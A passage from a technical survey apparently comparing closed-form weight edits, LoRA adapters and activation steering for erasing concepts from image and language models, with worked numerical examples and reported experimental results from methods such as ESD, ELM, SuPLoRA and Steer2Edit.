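∇log P(x) − η[∇log P(x | c) − ∇log P(x)]

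A diffusion model's noise predictions estimate these gradients up to a scale factor, so replacing each gradient with the matching prediction gives the target. The original model therefore also serves as the classifier for the concept.

ESD therefore needs only the concept's name and no pictures. In each training step, the model being trained produces a partly finished picture for that name. The frozen copy predicts the noise twice, with and without the name, and the two predictions are combined into the target. The copy has to stay frozen so that the target doesn't change as the model is trained. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which describes ESD as a baseline, gives the loss as the average squared distance between the edited model's prediction and this target. The original experiments used 1,000 training steps, with one picture per step.

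Gradients flow back from the output through the whole network, so the objective is end-to-end for a single denoising step. But a finished picture takes dozens of steps, and the loss doesn't measure whether a viewer would recognise Van Gogh in it. The loss also has no preservation term like UCE's, so any protection for other concepts has to come from the choice of η and of which layers to train.

Gandikota and colleagues tested training two different sets of layers. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt affects the image. Erasing Van Gogh this way removed his style from images whose prompts named him and changed other artists' styles little. ESD-u trains the remaining layers, which contribute to a visual concept even if the prompt never mentions it. Erasing Van Gogh with ESD-u also removed aspects of his style from images in other artists' styles. The researchers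 recommend ESD-x for named styles and ESD-u for concepts that should disappear however the user words the prompt. UCE can't remove a concept independently of the prompt as ESD-u does, because it edits only the matrices that process the prompt. But even ESD-u sometimes removed only a concept's most distinctive parts, such as the crosses on churches.

As published, ESD trains the chosen weights directly, with no limit on the rank of the change, so it is not a LoRA method. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, call its loss a central building block that many later fine-tuning methods reuse, and other researchers have since combined it with adapters. *EraseAnything++* (2026) adapts the loss to Flux, a newer image generator that predicts a velocity (the direction from noise towards a picture) where older models predict noise. It puts all the trainable numbers in LoRA adapters, and adds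 a term that suppresses attention to the concept and a requirement that predictions for a list of other concepts stay the same. *Mosaic* (2026) also trains adapters, on two of the attention projections, alternating between steps that suppress the concept and steps that preserve others. Both methods add protection for other concepts, which the original loss lacks and UCE provides through its preserve list.

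A loss that works on one model may work less well on a closely related one. Ziv and Sharif applied EraseAnything, a LoRA-based method, to a version of Flux that takes 50 steps per picture and to a faster version that takes 4. On the slower model, it cut the share of test pictures that a detector flagged as explicit from 25.6% to 8.2%. On the faster one, the share fell only from 32.8% to 16.3%. They attribute part of the problem to the training method used for fast models, which can distort the difference between predictions that ESD's loss relies on.

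### ELM: training a language model to write like a novice

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) applies a similar idea to text. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, say that ESD inspired it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and these probabilities change if the text begins with a note about who wrote it. To erase Harry Potter, the developer could use one prefix that introduces an expert on the books and another that introduces someone who has never read them. The target probability for a word w is then

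P_target(w) ∝ P(w) × [P(w | novice) / P(w | expert)]^η

On a log scale, this adds η times the difference between the outputs of two runs of the original model. LoRRA does the same with activations, and ESD does it with noise predictions. In all three cases, the developer runs the original model under two conditions to get the direction of the change, then uses training to find weights that produce it.

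In a toy case with two possible words, the original model gives "wand" a probability of 40% and "stick" 60%. The expert prefix changes these to 60% and 40%, and the novice prefix changes them to 10% and 90%. If η = 1, the unnormalised scores are 0.4 × 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.067 for "wand" and 0.6 × 0.9/0.4 = 1.35 for "stick", so the probability of "wand" falls to about 5%. Gandikota and colleagues settled on η = 500, at which "wand" would effectively never appear. They note that the edited models' text sometimes lacks coherence, and suggest that the change in probabilities may be too strong.

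The full loss has up to three terms. The erase term compares the edited model's probabilities with the target on texts about the concept. The retain term compares the edited model's probabilities with the original model's on other texts. The fluency term, which Gandikota and colleagues recommend for smaller models, trains the model on continuations sampled from the target distribution, so that it still writes readable prose when prompted about the erased concept. ELM therefore needs more data than ESD. To erase Harry Potter, the group used 3,000 extracts of up to 700 characters from the novels.

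They trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, to forget hazardous biology, leaving out one of the three terms at a time. The original model scored 64.4% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology and 58.5% on one of general knowledge, where guessing would give 25% on either. With all three terms, the scores were 29.7% and 56.6%. Without the erase term, the model kept its knowledge of hazardous biology. Without the retain term, the general knowledge score fell to 23.6%. Dropping the fluency term had little effect on either score, but the model wrote gibberish when asked about the erased subject. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, stayed fluent without the fluency term.

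ELM's objective is end-to-end because it is defined on the model's output probabilities. The adapters are small and sit early in the network (rank 4, in layers 4 to 7 of Zephyr), and gradients reach them through all the later layers. The low rank seems to limit damage to general knowledge. When Gandikota and colleagues trained the same layers without a rank limit, the biology score fell further, to 25.4%, but the general knowledge score fell to 45.2%, compared with 56.6% with adapters. This is one comparison on one model, and among the adapters they tried, a higher rank made no clear difference.

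ELM lowered a Llama 2 chat model's score on questions about the Harry Potter books from 66.4% to 38.3%, while the model's general score fell from 47.0% to 45.3%. The edited model still scored 13 points above guessing on the Harry Potter questions, which suggests that some knowledge survived. In the biology case, the group also trained linear classifiers on the edited model's activations and found accuracy close to chance at every layer. These findings are experimental and hold for the questions and classifiers that the group tried. For LEACE, there is a proof that it achieves a related property on the activations to which a developer fits it.

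### Restricting what the adapter can change

All three losses risk changing other concepts to some extent, and the retain term protects those concepts only to the extent that its sample of texts covers them. The adapter can also be designed to protect them. The first step of LoRA training doesn't change the layer's output for inputs that are perpendicular to every row of A. In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) make this true throughout training by choosing A beforehand and keeping it fixed. They call the design SuPLoRA, for supertype-preserving low-rank adaptation.

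It addresses a problem with erasing many related concepts. When Tu and colleagues removed the likenesses of more and more celebrities from an image generator, its pictures of people in general got worse. They therefore group the unwanted concepts under a broader one, the supertype, such as "person" for celebrities or "bird" for macaws and bald eagles. One adapter then erases each group. To build it, they collect the embeddings of descriptions of the supertype, find the main directions in which these embeddings lie, and fill A with rows perpendicular to those directions. Only B is trained. (Their paper uses the letters A and B the other way round.)

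If an embedding s lies in the protected directions, then As = 0 and

(W + BA)s = Ws + B(As) = Ws

whatever numbers training puts in B. This is an algebraic guarantee inside a trained method. It is the counterpart of the condition that Kim and colleagues imposed on their projection edit, except that theirs protects directions in a matrix's output and SuPLoRA protects directions in its input. The adapters sit on the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers, which read the prompt's embeddings straight from the text encoder. Since the text encoder doesn't change, a protected input reaches every one of these layers unaltered, and the drift that Kim and colleagues had to correct does not arise.

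The guarantee has limits. Tu and colleagues keep only the main directions of a sample of descriptions, so a new phrase for "bird" may fall partly outside them. When they erase several groups, they also combine the adapters into one set of weights by minimising a sum of squared errors, which may not preserve any single output exactly. A does not protect concepts outside the supertype. In the two-dimensional example, where "dog" is (0, 1), "cartoon" is (1, 0) and "Snoopy" is (1, 1), A must be a multiple of (1, 0) to protect "dog", so the adapter changes the outputs for "cartoon" and "Snoopy" by exactly the same amount.

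The algebra also doesn't determine whether the unwanted concepts disappear. That depends on how B is trained, and Tu and colleagues use a loss from MACE, an earlier method. An image-segmentation tool marks where the concept appears in a training picture, and the loss penalises attention from the concept's words to that region. A standard denoising loss on the rest of the picture maintains general quality. After Tu and colleagues erased 30 celebrities, 30 kinds of object and explicit content, classifiers still recognised the erased celebrity in 7.5% of pictures and the erased object in 4.2%.

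Their comparison of four designs helps separate the effect of freezing A from that of choosing it well. They measured how closely pictures of the supertypes matched the prompts, and how often a classifier recognised celebrities they had not erased.

| Design | Supertype score | Other celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 25.19 | 79.12% |
| Random A, frozen | 26.08 | 81.12% |
| Chosen A, trained | 25.22 | 79.83% |
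| Chosen A, frozen (SuPLoRA) | 26.21 | 83.38% |

Freezing a random A gave most of the improvement on supertypes, which Tu and colleagues attribute to the adapter being less flexible. Choosing A to protect the supertype added only 0.13 points on supertypes, but it gave about half of the gain on other celebrities. Nearly all the benefit of choosing A this way disappeared when training could change A.

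## Can one kind of edit be rewritten as the other?

A developer can write any projection edit as a rank-one LoRA adapter without training, but most rank-one adapters are not projection edits. Although an adapter can represent a projection edit, training one would not necessarily produce that edit.

### The projection edit as an adapter

The projection edit replaces W with W − rrᵀW, where r is the concept direction scaled to length one. A LoRA adapter replaces W with W + BA. The two results are equal if

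B = −r and A = rᵀW

because BA is then −rrᵀW. B is a single column and A a single row, so the adapter has rank one. In the earlier example, W = [[2, 0], [0, 1]] and r = (0.6, 0.8), which gives B = (−0.6, −0.8) and A = (1.2, 0.8). Their product is

BA = [[−0.72, −0.48], [−0.96, −0.64]]

and adding it to W gives [[1.28, −0.48], [−0.96, 0.36]], the same matrix as before.

For an input x, Ax = rᵀWx is the amount of r in W's output, and B subtracts that amount. When x = (1, 1), Ax is 2, so the adapter adds (−1.2, −1.6).

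A developer could save this B and A in the same file format as a trained adapter and load them with the same software. But publishing the two factors separately would make the edit reversible, because A = rᵀW is the part of W that the edit removes.

The other closed-form edits can also be written as adapters. In the table, M is the matrix that UCE inverts, and the other symbols are the ones used earlier for each method.

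| Closed-form edit | B | A | What an ordinary adapter leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | −r | rᵀW | Correction to the biases |
| Projection with protected directions | −u/(u · u) | bᵀW | Correction to the biases |
| UCE, one concept | W(c* − c) | cᵀM⁻¹ | Nothing |
| LEACE, merged into the next matrix | −Wδ | δᵀΣ⁻¹/(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) | Change to the next layer's bias |

In the UCE row, the edit that maps "Snoopy" to "dog" and preserves "dog" has B = (−2, 0) and A = (1, 0). SuPLoRA's rule would fix the same A in advance, since protecting "dog" requires a multiple of (1, 0). Here the least-squares formula and the trained adapter's design restrict the update to the same inputs.

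An adapter of limited rank can't reproduce every closed-form edit. UCE's update can have as many independent directions as there are concepts to erase, so an edit that removes 100 artists may need rank 100. An orthogonal edit replaces W with PW, which is the same as adding (P − I)W, and this update can have full rank. Matching a complete projection edit would also require an adapter on every matrix that writes to the residual stream, whereas LoRRA uses adapters in only some layers.

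### Adapters that are not projection edits

The projection formula covers only a small part of the possible rank-one adapters. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-one adapter has 8,192 trainable numbers, but only 8,191 are free because doubling B and halving A leaves BA unchanged. The formula has only 4,095 free numbers, which specify the unit-length direction r. Once the developer chooses r, the formula determines both B and A.

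The gap in free numbers grows when more matrices are edited. Suppose a model has 64 matrices of this size that write to the residual stream. The usual projection edit applies the same r to all of them, so it still has 4,095 free numbers. Training can set A and B separately for each matrix, which gives 64 × 8,191 = 524,224 free numbers.

To find an adapter outside the formula's reach, keep B = (−0.6, −0.8) but change A to (1, 0). The new matrix is

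W + BA = [[1.4, 0], [−0.8, 1]]

This matrix is invertible, so it can produce any output, including outputs along r. A projection edit always makes one output direction impossible. The adapter is therefore not a projection edit for r or any other direction, even though everything it adds lies along r.

An adapter also stops matching the formula if only its strength changes. With A = rᵀW and B = −2r, the adapter reverses the output's component along r instead of removing it, so a component of 2 becomes −2. LoRRA's targets can also go past zero in this way.

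Some adapters block r completely without being the projection edit. The requirement rᵀ(W + BA) = 0 means that

(r · B)A = −rᵀW

If rᵀW is not zero, A has to be a multiple of it. B needs a component along r of the matching size, but its other components are free. For instance, with A = (1.2, 0.8) and B = (0.2, −1.4), r · B is −1 and the new matrix is [[2.24, 0.16], [−1.68, −0.12]]. This matrix has no output along r, but it moves whatever the original matrix would have output there to the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). The input (1, 1) now gives (2.4, −1.8), which is 3 units along that direction, compared with 1 for the original matrix. Projection is the smallest change that blocks r, and adapters whose B also has components perpendicular to r make larger changes.

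A trained adapter could therefore also have the property that Rimsky describes as "cannot write to that direction." It has this property exactly only if it satisfies an equation for every coordinate of A.

The least-squares edit is more flexible than projection. Suppose someone has trained an adapter and obtained a new matrix W_new. They could choose inputs c that span the input space and set the target for each to W_new c. With no preservation terms, W_new is the only matrix with zero error, so the formula returns the trained weights exactly. A closed-form edit can therefore reproduce any LoRA result, but only for someone who already knows what the trained matrix should output, because the formula doesn't supply the targets.

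### A formula with adjustable strength

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, derive an edit that lies between projection and a freely trained adapter. They start from a difference-in-averages vector and compute a rank-one update for each attention head and each neuron in the feed-forward layers, without training. For a unit direction r, the update is

ΔW = λrkᵀ

They choose the output direction r so that the edit changes nothing perpendicular to the concept direction. They choose the input direction k so that the change correlates as strongly as possible with the amount of r that the component already writes. That amount is rᵀWx, so setting k to a multiple of Wᵀr makes the change proportional to it, which maximizes the correlation. The edit therefore has the same two directions as the projection edit.

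Only the strength λ differs. If k has length one, projection corresponds to λ = −‖Wᵀr‖, which is about −1.44 in the running example. Using half that value would halve what the component writes along r, and a positive value would amplify it. Sun and colleagues instead calculate λ from the cosine between the concept direction and the component's average output. They subtract a threshold from the cosine's absolute value, set the result to zero if it is negative, then rescale it and restore the cosine's sign. With a threshold of 0.2 and a rescaling factor of 2, a cosine of 0.5 gives λ = 0.6, a cosine of −0.4 gives λ = −0.4, and a cosine of 0.1 gives no edit.

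This leaves alone components that have little to do with the behaviour, but it no longer guarantees that nothing writes along r. A component whose output averages zero along r may still write strongly along r for particular inputs, and the rule would not edit it. Sun and colleagues wanted to adjust behaviours while keeping the model useful. At matched performance on other tasks, their edit did 12.2% better than the strongest steering method at shortening a model's reasoning.

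### Fixed vectors and input-dependent changes

A steering vector adds the same vector to the activations for every input. A rank-one adapter adds BAx, where B is a fixed vector and Ax is a number that depends on the input x. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the adapter as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight. Adapters of higher rank add several such vectors. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) interprets the rows of A as conditions and the columns of B as steering directions. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) uses the same idea to build an adapter where only the few most strongly triggered pairs act on a given input.

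Subtracting a fixed vector can't reproduce a projection edit. In the running example, the input (1, 1) produces 2 units along r and (1, −1) produces 0.4. Subtracting the average, 1.2 units, leaves 0.8 for the first input and −0.8 for the second. An adapter usually can't reproduce a fixed vector exactly either, because it would need a row A for which Ax is the same for every input. It can come close if some component of the activations hardly varies.

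Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put these methods into one formula. A layer that computes Wh + b becomes

(W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

where m₁ and m₂ set the strength. LoRA changes only W, steering changes only b, and ordinary fine-tuning of a layer can change both. Xu and colleagues call all three "dynamic weight updates". Projection also fits the formula, with ΔW = −rrᵀW and, if the layer has a bias, Δb = −r(r · b). Projection therefore needs a change to W, which ordinary steering doesn't.

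Any linear change to a layer's output fits the shared notation, so the notation is not strong evidence that the methods are alike. Xu and colleagues also compared how the methods behave as their strength increases. They gave two chat models pairs of answers to the same question, one with a target trait and one without, and measured preference and utility. Preference is the log of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Utility is the log-odds that the model gives either answer. If a terse answer has probability 0.03 and a rambling one 0.01, the preference for terseness is log 3 ≈ 1.1 and the utility is log(0.04/0.96) ≈ −3.2.

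Preference first rose roughly in proportion to the strength of the intervention and then levelled off, for steering vectors, LoRA and single-layer fine-tuning. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as the intervention grew. Xu and colleagues suggest that strong interventions of any kind push activations outside the region that later layers can process reliably. This makes the trade-off between control and side effects look similar across methods, but two methods with similar curves may still change different answers.

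Training can also produce the direction for a projection. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) train a vector w by gradient descent on examples with and without a concept. They add w to the activation to strengthen the concept. To suppress it, they subtract the activation's component along w, but only when that component is positive. This condition makes the operation nonlinear, so it can't be merged into a weight matrix. Without the condition, the operation would be an ordinary projection along a trained direction.

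### Where activation changes and weight changes part ways

Steinhardt had suggested in 2023 that what works on activations usually works on weights as well. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work out how far this holds for the feed-forward component of a language model. In most current models, this component computes

GLU(h) = W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h)

where φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. W_g and W_u read the input, and W_d writes the output.

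If someone changes the input by a small Δh, the output changes by approximately

W_d[(φ′(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h) ⊙ W_gΔh + φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_uΔh]

Small changes to the three matrices give almost the same expression, with (ΔW_g)h in place of W_gΔh, (ΔW_u)h in place of W_uΔh, and an extra term, (ΔW_d)m, where m is the input to W_d. This is the first-order equivalence that Adila and colleagues report. The equivalence is only in form, because a single Δh usually can't exactly reproduce the effects of both ΔW_g and ΔW_u.

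A projection edit acts through the extra term. In a feed-forward component, the edit changes only W_d, which writes to the residual stream, so its whole effect is (ΔW_d)m = −r(r · W_d m). Steering the component's input produces no corresponding term. Adila and colleagues therefore recommend steering the component's output instead. If the steering rule subtracts the output's projection onto r, it matches the projection edit exactly, however large the edit is.

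For other updates, the first-order argument holds only while the changes are small. For example, if h² starts at h = 2 and h increases by 0.1, the first-order estimate of the increase in h² is 0.4, and the true increase is 0.41. If h increases by 2, the estimate is 8 and the true increase is 12. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their link is local and may fail for large changes. Erasure may well require large changes, as when an edit moves the average for rambling answers from 8 units along the concept direction to 0.

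They also prove that the two kinds of change can produce different functions. Suppose the residual stream entering a block is (x, 0). The block adds ReLU(x) to the first coordinate, where ReLU(x) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. For x = 1 the result is (2, 0), and for x = −1 it is (−1, 0).

Fine-tuning the block's output weights changes only what the block adds. It could copy ReLU(x) into the second coordinate, which would then be 1 when x is 1 and 0 when x is −1. But when x is −1, the block adds nothing whatever its output weights are, so the result stays (−1, 0). Steering after the block multiplies the whole result by a matrix, so it could set the first coordinate to zero in both cases. But it can only set the second coordinate to 2c when x is 1 and −c when x is −1, for some fixed number c, so it can't produce 1 and 0.

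The example explains why any single-layer weight edit, trained or not, has difficulty erasing a concept. Information written by an earlier layer may pass through the edited block unchanged. In a real network, the feed-forward component has thousands of internal coordinates, so training might find weights that cancel much of what arrives, but the structure doesn't guarantee it.

Adila and colleagues use "steering" to mean more than adding a fixed vector. Their main method trains a small low-rank map that computes a different shift for each activation. On average across six reasoning benchmarks, these maps came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, depending on the model. A version that trained only one vector at each location fell 1.7 to 4.7 points short. So much of the benefit of fine-tuning on these tasks needed no input-dependent change, but some of it did.

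Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, prove a related result for steering through features. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to express each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, each with its own direction. A trained adapter then calculates how much to strengthen or weaken each feature. For activations close to a given x, the steered activation has the form (I + D)x + c, and the next weight matrix turns it into

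W((I + D)x + c) = (W + WD)x + Wc

WD has the form of a LoRA update, and its rank is at most the number of features the adapter changes. That number averaged 95 in a 2-billion-parameter model and 58 in a 9-billion-parameter one.

Ferrao and colleagues conclude that feature steering is a restricted kind of LoRA update. But D and c depend on x, because the adapter leaves out any feature whose score is below a threshold, and the scores change with x. An ordinary LoRA adapter has one BA for all inputs and no bias term. The theorem therefore matches feature steering to a different LoRA update in each region of activations, plus a bias. The proof also doesn't cover the residual connections that let activations bypass a layer.

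### What trained adapters add

Training may use only part of the freedom that an adapter has in theory. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined adapters through which a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model had learned something its training examples never stated. In one task, the model saw inputs and outputs of a function with a code name and later had to describe the function. In another, it learned to choose either risky or safe options and then had to report its own attitude to risk.

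The adapters had rank 64, so each could have added vectors in 64 independent directions. Wang and colleagues recorded the vectors that an adapter in a single layer added at 40 word positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The cosine similarity between each pair of vectors was almost always close to 1 in absolute value, so the adapter added vectors along nearly one fixed line. But this measure ignores length and sign, so a projection edit, which only adds vectors along r, would also score 1 on every pair. The similarities therefore show that the update was close to rank one in practice, but not that it added a constant amount.

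To test that, Wang and colleagues extracted the direction from an adapter and added a fixed amount of it to the activations. On the function task, this matched the adapter in early layers, but the results varied more and generalised worse. They also trained steering vectors from scratch, which matched or outperformed the adapters on every task except a backdoor task, where both methods failed the final test.

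For the code-named functions, an obvious vector to compute by averaging is the average activation on the function's real name minus that on its code name. The trained vectors had very low similarity to this difference, and training with different random seeds gave different vectors. Several directions can evidently produce the same behaviour, so a trained adapter can be close to rank one without being close to the result of any formula based on averages.

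The experiments by Meral and colleagues show both effects in image generators. They took six models that other groups had trained with a reward, for example for rendering requested words correctly, mostly through LoRA adapters. They froze the original models and fitted fixed vectors to reproduce the trained models' predictions. The vectors were the same for every prompt and every part of the picture, yet they recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the improvement in reward. Averaging the changes in activations worked much less well: in the model trained to render words, averaged vectors recovered 21.5% of the gain, compared with 94.4% for fitted ones. Since the fitted vectors hold no information about the prompt, the model's unchanged layers must combine the constant shift with what they compute from the prompt.

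Ferrao and colleagues' results are a counterexample. They tried adding a difference-in-averages vector at a range of strengths to make a model prefer the answers that people prefer. This lowered the training loss somewhat, but far less than their input-dependent adapter did. They did not train a fixed vector for this comparison, so we can't tell whether the vector did worse because it was fixed or because it was computed from averages rather than trained.

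In *Direction or Magnitude?*, Wen, Song and colleagues (2026) trained rank-one adapters on commonsense reasoning questions, then froze the two directions in each adapter and discarded its strength. They then trained one number per matrix to set the strength again. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this meant training 224 numbers instead of 2,621,440. Average accuracy on eight tests was 87.5%, compared with 87.2% for the full rank-one adapter. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training 196 numbers gave 88.7%, compared with 88.5% for the full adapter.

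The 224 numbers were enough only because an earlier training run had found the directions. Wen and colleagues also built a method that computes input directions from the model's activations on the task, gives each one a set of random output directions, and trains only the coefficients that combine them. On the Qwen model, this method needed 200,704 coefficients to match the rank-one adapter's 88.5%, about 900 times as many as when the directions came from training. The projection edit gets both its directions and its strength from one concept direction, so its success depends mostly on how good that direction is.

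Wang and colleagues, Wen and colleagues, and Meral and colleagues all studied training that adds or improves a behaviour, and none of them tested erasure. A model can show a new behaviour once one internal route to it works, and a single direction may be enough to open that route. Erasing a concept requires blocking every route the model could still use, which may take more directions.

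## Given the same goal, does training arrive at the closed-form edit?

Training arrives at the closed-form edit when the goal is a least-squares objective for a single layer and the developer trains the whole weight matrix from its original values. Training a LoRA adapter toward the same goal can produce a different matrix. Losses that cover a whole model usually have no closed-form solution, so the result depends on how the training runs.

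### Training a whole matrix

Suppose a developer wants W to produce the output v for the input k. A natural loss is half the squared error, ½‖Wk − v‖², whose gradient is (Wk − v)kᵀ. Each step of gradient descent therefore changes W by a column vector times kᵀ, and the total change has the same form. So training never changes the output for an input perpendicular to k.

Exactly one change of this form meets the goal. Any other change that meets the goal differs from this one by a matrix M with Mk = 0. The rows of M are perpendicular to k, so by Pythagoras's theorem adding M increases the norm of the change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Gradient descent therefore converges to the smallest-norm change that meets the goal. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, show more generally that, in linear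 regression with any number of inputs, gradient descent converges to the least-squares solution with the smallest norm if it starts at zero, as ΔW does in a weight edit, and takes small enough steps.

The formula leads to the same matrix. UCE's λ term, which penalises changes to W, is ridge regularisation. As λ shrinks to zero, the ridge solution also approaches the solution with the smallest norm.

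For example, let W be the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, let k = (0.6, 0.8), and let the target output be zero. The formula gives ΔW = −kkᵀ/(1 + λ), which approaches

−kkᵀ = [[−0.36, −0.48], [−0.48, −0.64]]

This is also the projection edit for r = k, because W is the identity. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 halves the output for k at every step, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.3, 0.4), then to (0.15, 0.2). After ten steps, 1/1024 of the original output remains, and the update is −(1023/1024)kkᵀ. With a step size of 1, training would reach the formula's answer in one step.

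Whether training arrives at the closed-form edit depends on where it starts and when it stops. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, notes that gradient descent finds the smallest-norm solution only from certain starting points, such as zero. With a small ridge penalty, gradient descent ends close to that solution from any starting point.

Stopping early matters most for weak inputs. Suppose the concept also appears in a second input, perpendicular to k and a tenth as long. Ten training steps remove 99.9% of the output for k but only 5% for the second input, whereas the formula with λ near zero removes both. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) reports that stopping early acts much like a ridge penalty. In this example, the formula with λ = 0.2 removes 83% of the output for k and 5% for the weaker input.

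The result also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. According to *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (2025), different optimisers can favour different solutions when many fit equally well. Developers often train LoRA adapters with Adam, whose first step moves every number by about the same amount, however large its gradient. If every step worked that way, training in the example would end at about [[−0.43, −0.43], [−0.57, −0.57]]. This update also makes the output for k zero, but its norm is 1.01 instead of 1, and it changes the output for the perpendicular input (0.8, −0.6) by 0.14.

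### The same goal with a LoRA adapter

Now suppose the developer freezes A at (1, 0) and trains only B. The adapter adds B(A · k) = 0.6B to the output for k, so B has to be −k/0.6 = (−1, −1.33). The update is

BA = [[−1, 0], [−1.33, 0]]

The adapter's norm is 1.67. It meets the goal exactly, but it also changes the output for (0.8, −0.6) by 1.33, while the closed-form edit leaves that output unchanged. The adapter uses only the first coordinate of its input, so the size of its effect on each of the two inputs is proportional to that coordinate.

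Training B still leads to a closed-form answer, but to a more restricted problem. Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, derive it for a frozen A whose rows are perpendicular and of length one. If D is the ideal change to the matrix and Σ is the covariance of the inputs, the best B is

B = DΣAᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹

With D = −I and Σ = kkᵀ, this gives −k/0.6 again.

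The restriction can matter more in a wide layer. In a 4,096-wide layer with a rank-16 adapter whose frozen rows are random, Ak has a length of about √(16/4096) = 1/16 for a typical input k of length one. The adapter's update therefore has to be about 16 times as large as the smallest update that would erase the same output. On an unrelated random input of the same length, the adapter changes the output by about a quarter of the length of the erased output, while the closed-form edit changes it by about 1/64 of that length.

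This estimate is pessimistic because real activations are not spread evenly over all directions. Zhu and colleagues show that if the inputs span no more dimensions than the adapter's rank, a random A loses nothing, because B can reproduce what any trained adapter does on those inputs. In their experiments, adapters with a random frozen A performed about as well as ordinary ones. But this equivalence holds only for inputs like those in the training data, and side effects may appear on others.

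Training A as well brings the result closer to the closed-form edit without reaching it. The gradient for A is a multiple of kᵀ, so plain gradient descent moves A only along k. The starting value (1, 0) is the sum of 0.6 units along k and 0.8 units along (0.8, −0.6). In the limit of very small steps, training raises the part along k to 1.09 and sets B to −0.91k, but leaves the other part at 0.8. The finished adapter therefore still changes the output for the input (0.8, −0.6), by 0.91 × 0.8 = 0.73. Starting A at a tenth of the size makes this change much smaller.

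| How the developer finds the update | Norm of the update | Change for (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, or gradient descent on all of W | 1.00 | 0 |
| LoRA with A frozen at (1, 0) | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| LoRA with A trained from (1, 0) | 1.24 | 0.73 |
| LoRA with A trained from (0.1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.08 |

*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for adapters on a product of two matrices, assuming that the new task closely resembles the old one and that the ideal change has rank one. Training first aligns the adapters with the right directions, then reduces the loss. Starting with a smaller A gives better alignment and a lower final loss. It also makes training longer, but the added time grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the factor by which A is reduced.

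Weight decay, which pulls every trainable number slightly towards zero at each step, would gradually remove the leftover 0.8 in the example. Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025) argue in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum* that weight decay and starting B at zero together steer training towards solutions of low rank and small size. Their theorem allows one other outcome, a solution of high rank and large size, which they consider unlikely in practice.

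The starting point has most influence when many solutions meet the goal. Rushka and Klabjan (2026), in *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA*, analyse a loss that is zero whenever the diagonal entries of a matrix add up to a given total. Training the full matrix from zero spreads the total evenly along the diagonal. LoRA also reaches zero loss, at any rank, but ends at a multiple of A₀ᵀA₀, where A₀ is the random starting value of A. For a 4,096-wide matrix and rank 16, their formula gives an average squared relative difference of about 256, so the gap between the two solutions is typically about 16 times as large as the full-matrix solution. They also study a loss where the goal is the best low-rank approximation of a given matrix. From a suitable start, LoRA converges to that approximation, which a standard matrix decomposition would also give.

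### Local and end-to-end objectives

So far the goal has concerned one layer's output. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kim and Qi (2025) write the general losses for closed-form editing and fine-tuning in almost the same way. A closed-form edit minimises

‖W c_erase − W₀ c_target‖²

and fine-tuning minimises

‖Φ(z, c_erase) − Φ₀(z, c_target)‖²

Here c_erase and c_target are the embeddings of the unwanted concept and its replacement, z is a partly finished picture, and Φ is the whole image model. The subscript 0 marks the original weights. The first loss uses the output of one matrix, and the second uses the output of the whole network.

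The local and end-to-end goals can differ even when everything is linear. In the earlier example with the identity matrix and k = (0.6, 0.8), suppose the next layer uses only the first coordinate of the output. The local goal of a zero output requires an update of norm 1. The end-to-end goal requires only that the next layer receive zero, and gradient descent meets it with the update [[−0.36, −0.48], [0, 0]], whose norm is 0.6. This update is smaller because it doesn't change the second coordinate, which the next layer doesn't use. But k still produces an output of 0.8 in that coordinate, which a classifier could detect and later training could use.

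When the trained weights span several layers, the loss is generally no longer quadratic in them. The smallest example has two layers that each multiply by one number, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. The output for the input 1 is w₂w₁ = 2, and the goal is to make it zero. Setting either weight to zero is enough, and the smallest change is to set w₁ to zero. Gradient descent on ½(w₂w₁)² with very small steps comes close to that edit, ending at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1.73. With a step size of 0.5, the first step moves the weights to −1 and 1, and both then shrink towards zero, so training removes both layers' contributions when removing one would have been enough. The starting weights also matter. If they had been w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, small steps would have set w₂ to zero and kept most of w₁.

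A real network adds nonlinear functions, and the training examples may also change during training. In ESD, for instance, the model being trained produces the pictures, so each update to the weights affects the pictures used in the next step. A least-squares formula needs a fixed set of inputs and targets, which this kind of training doesn't provide.

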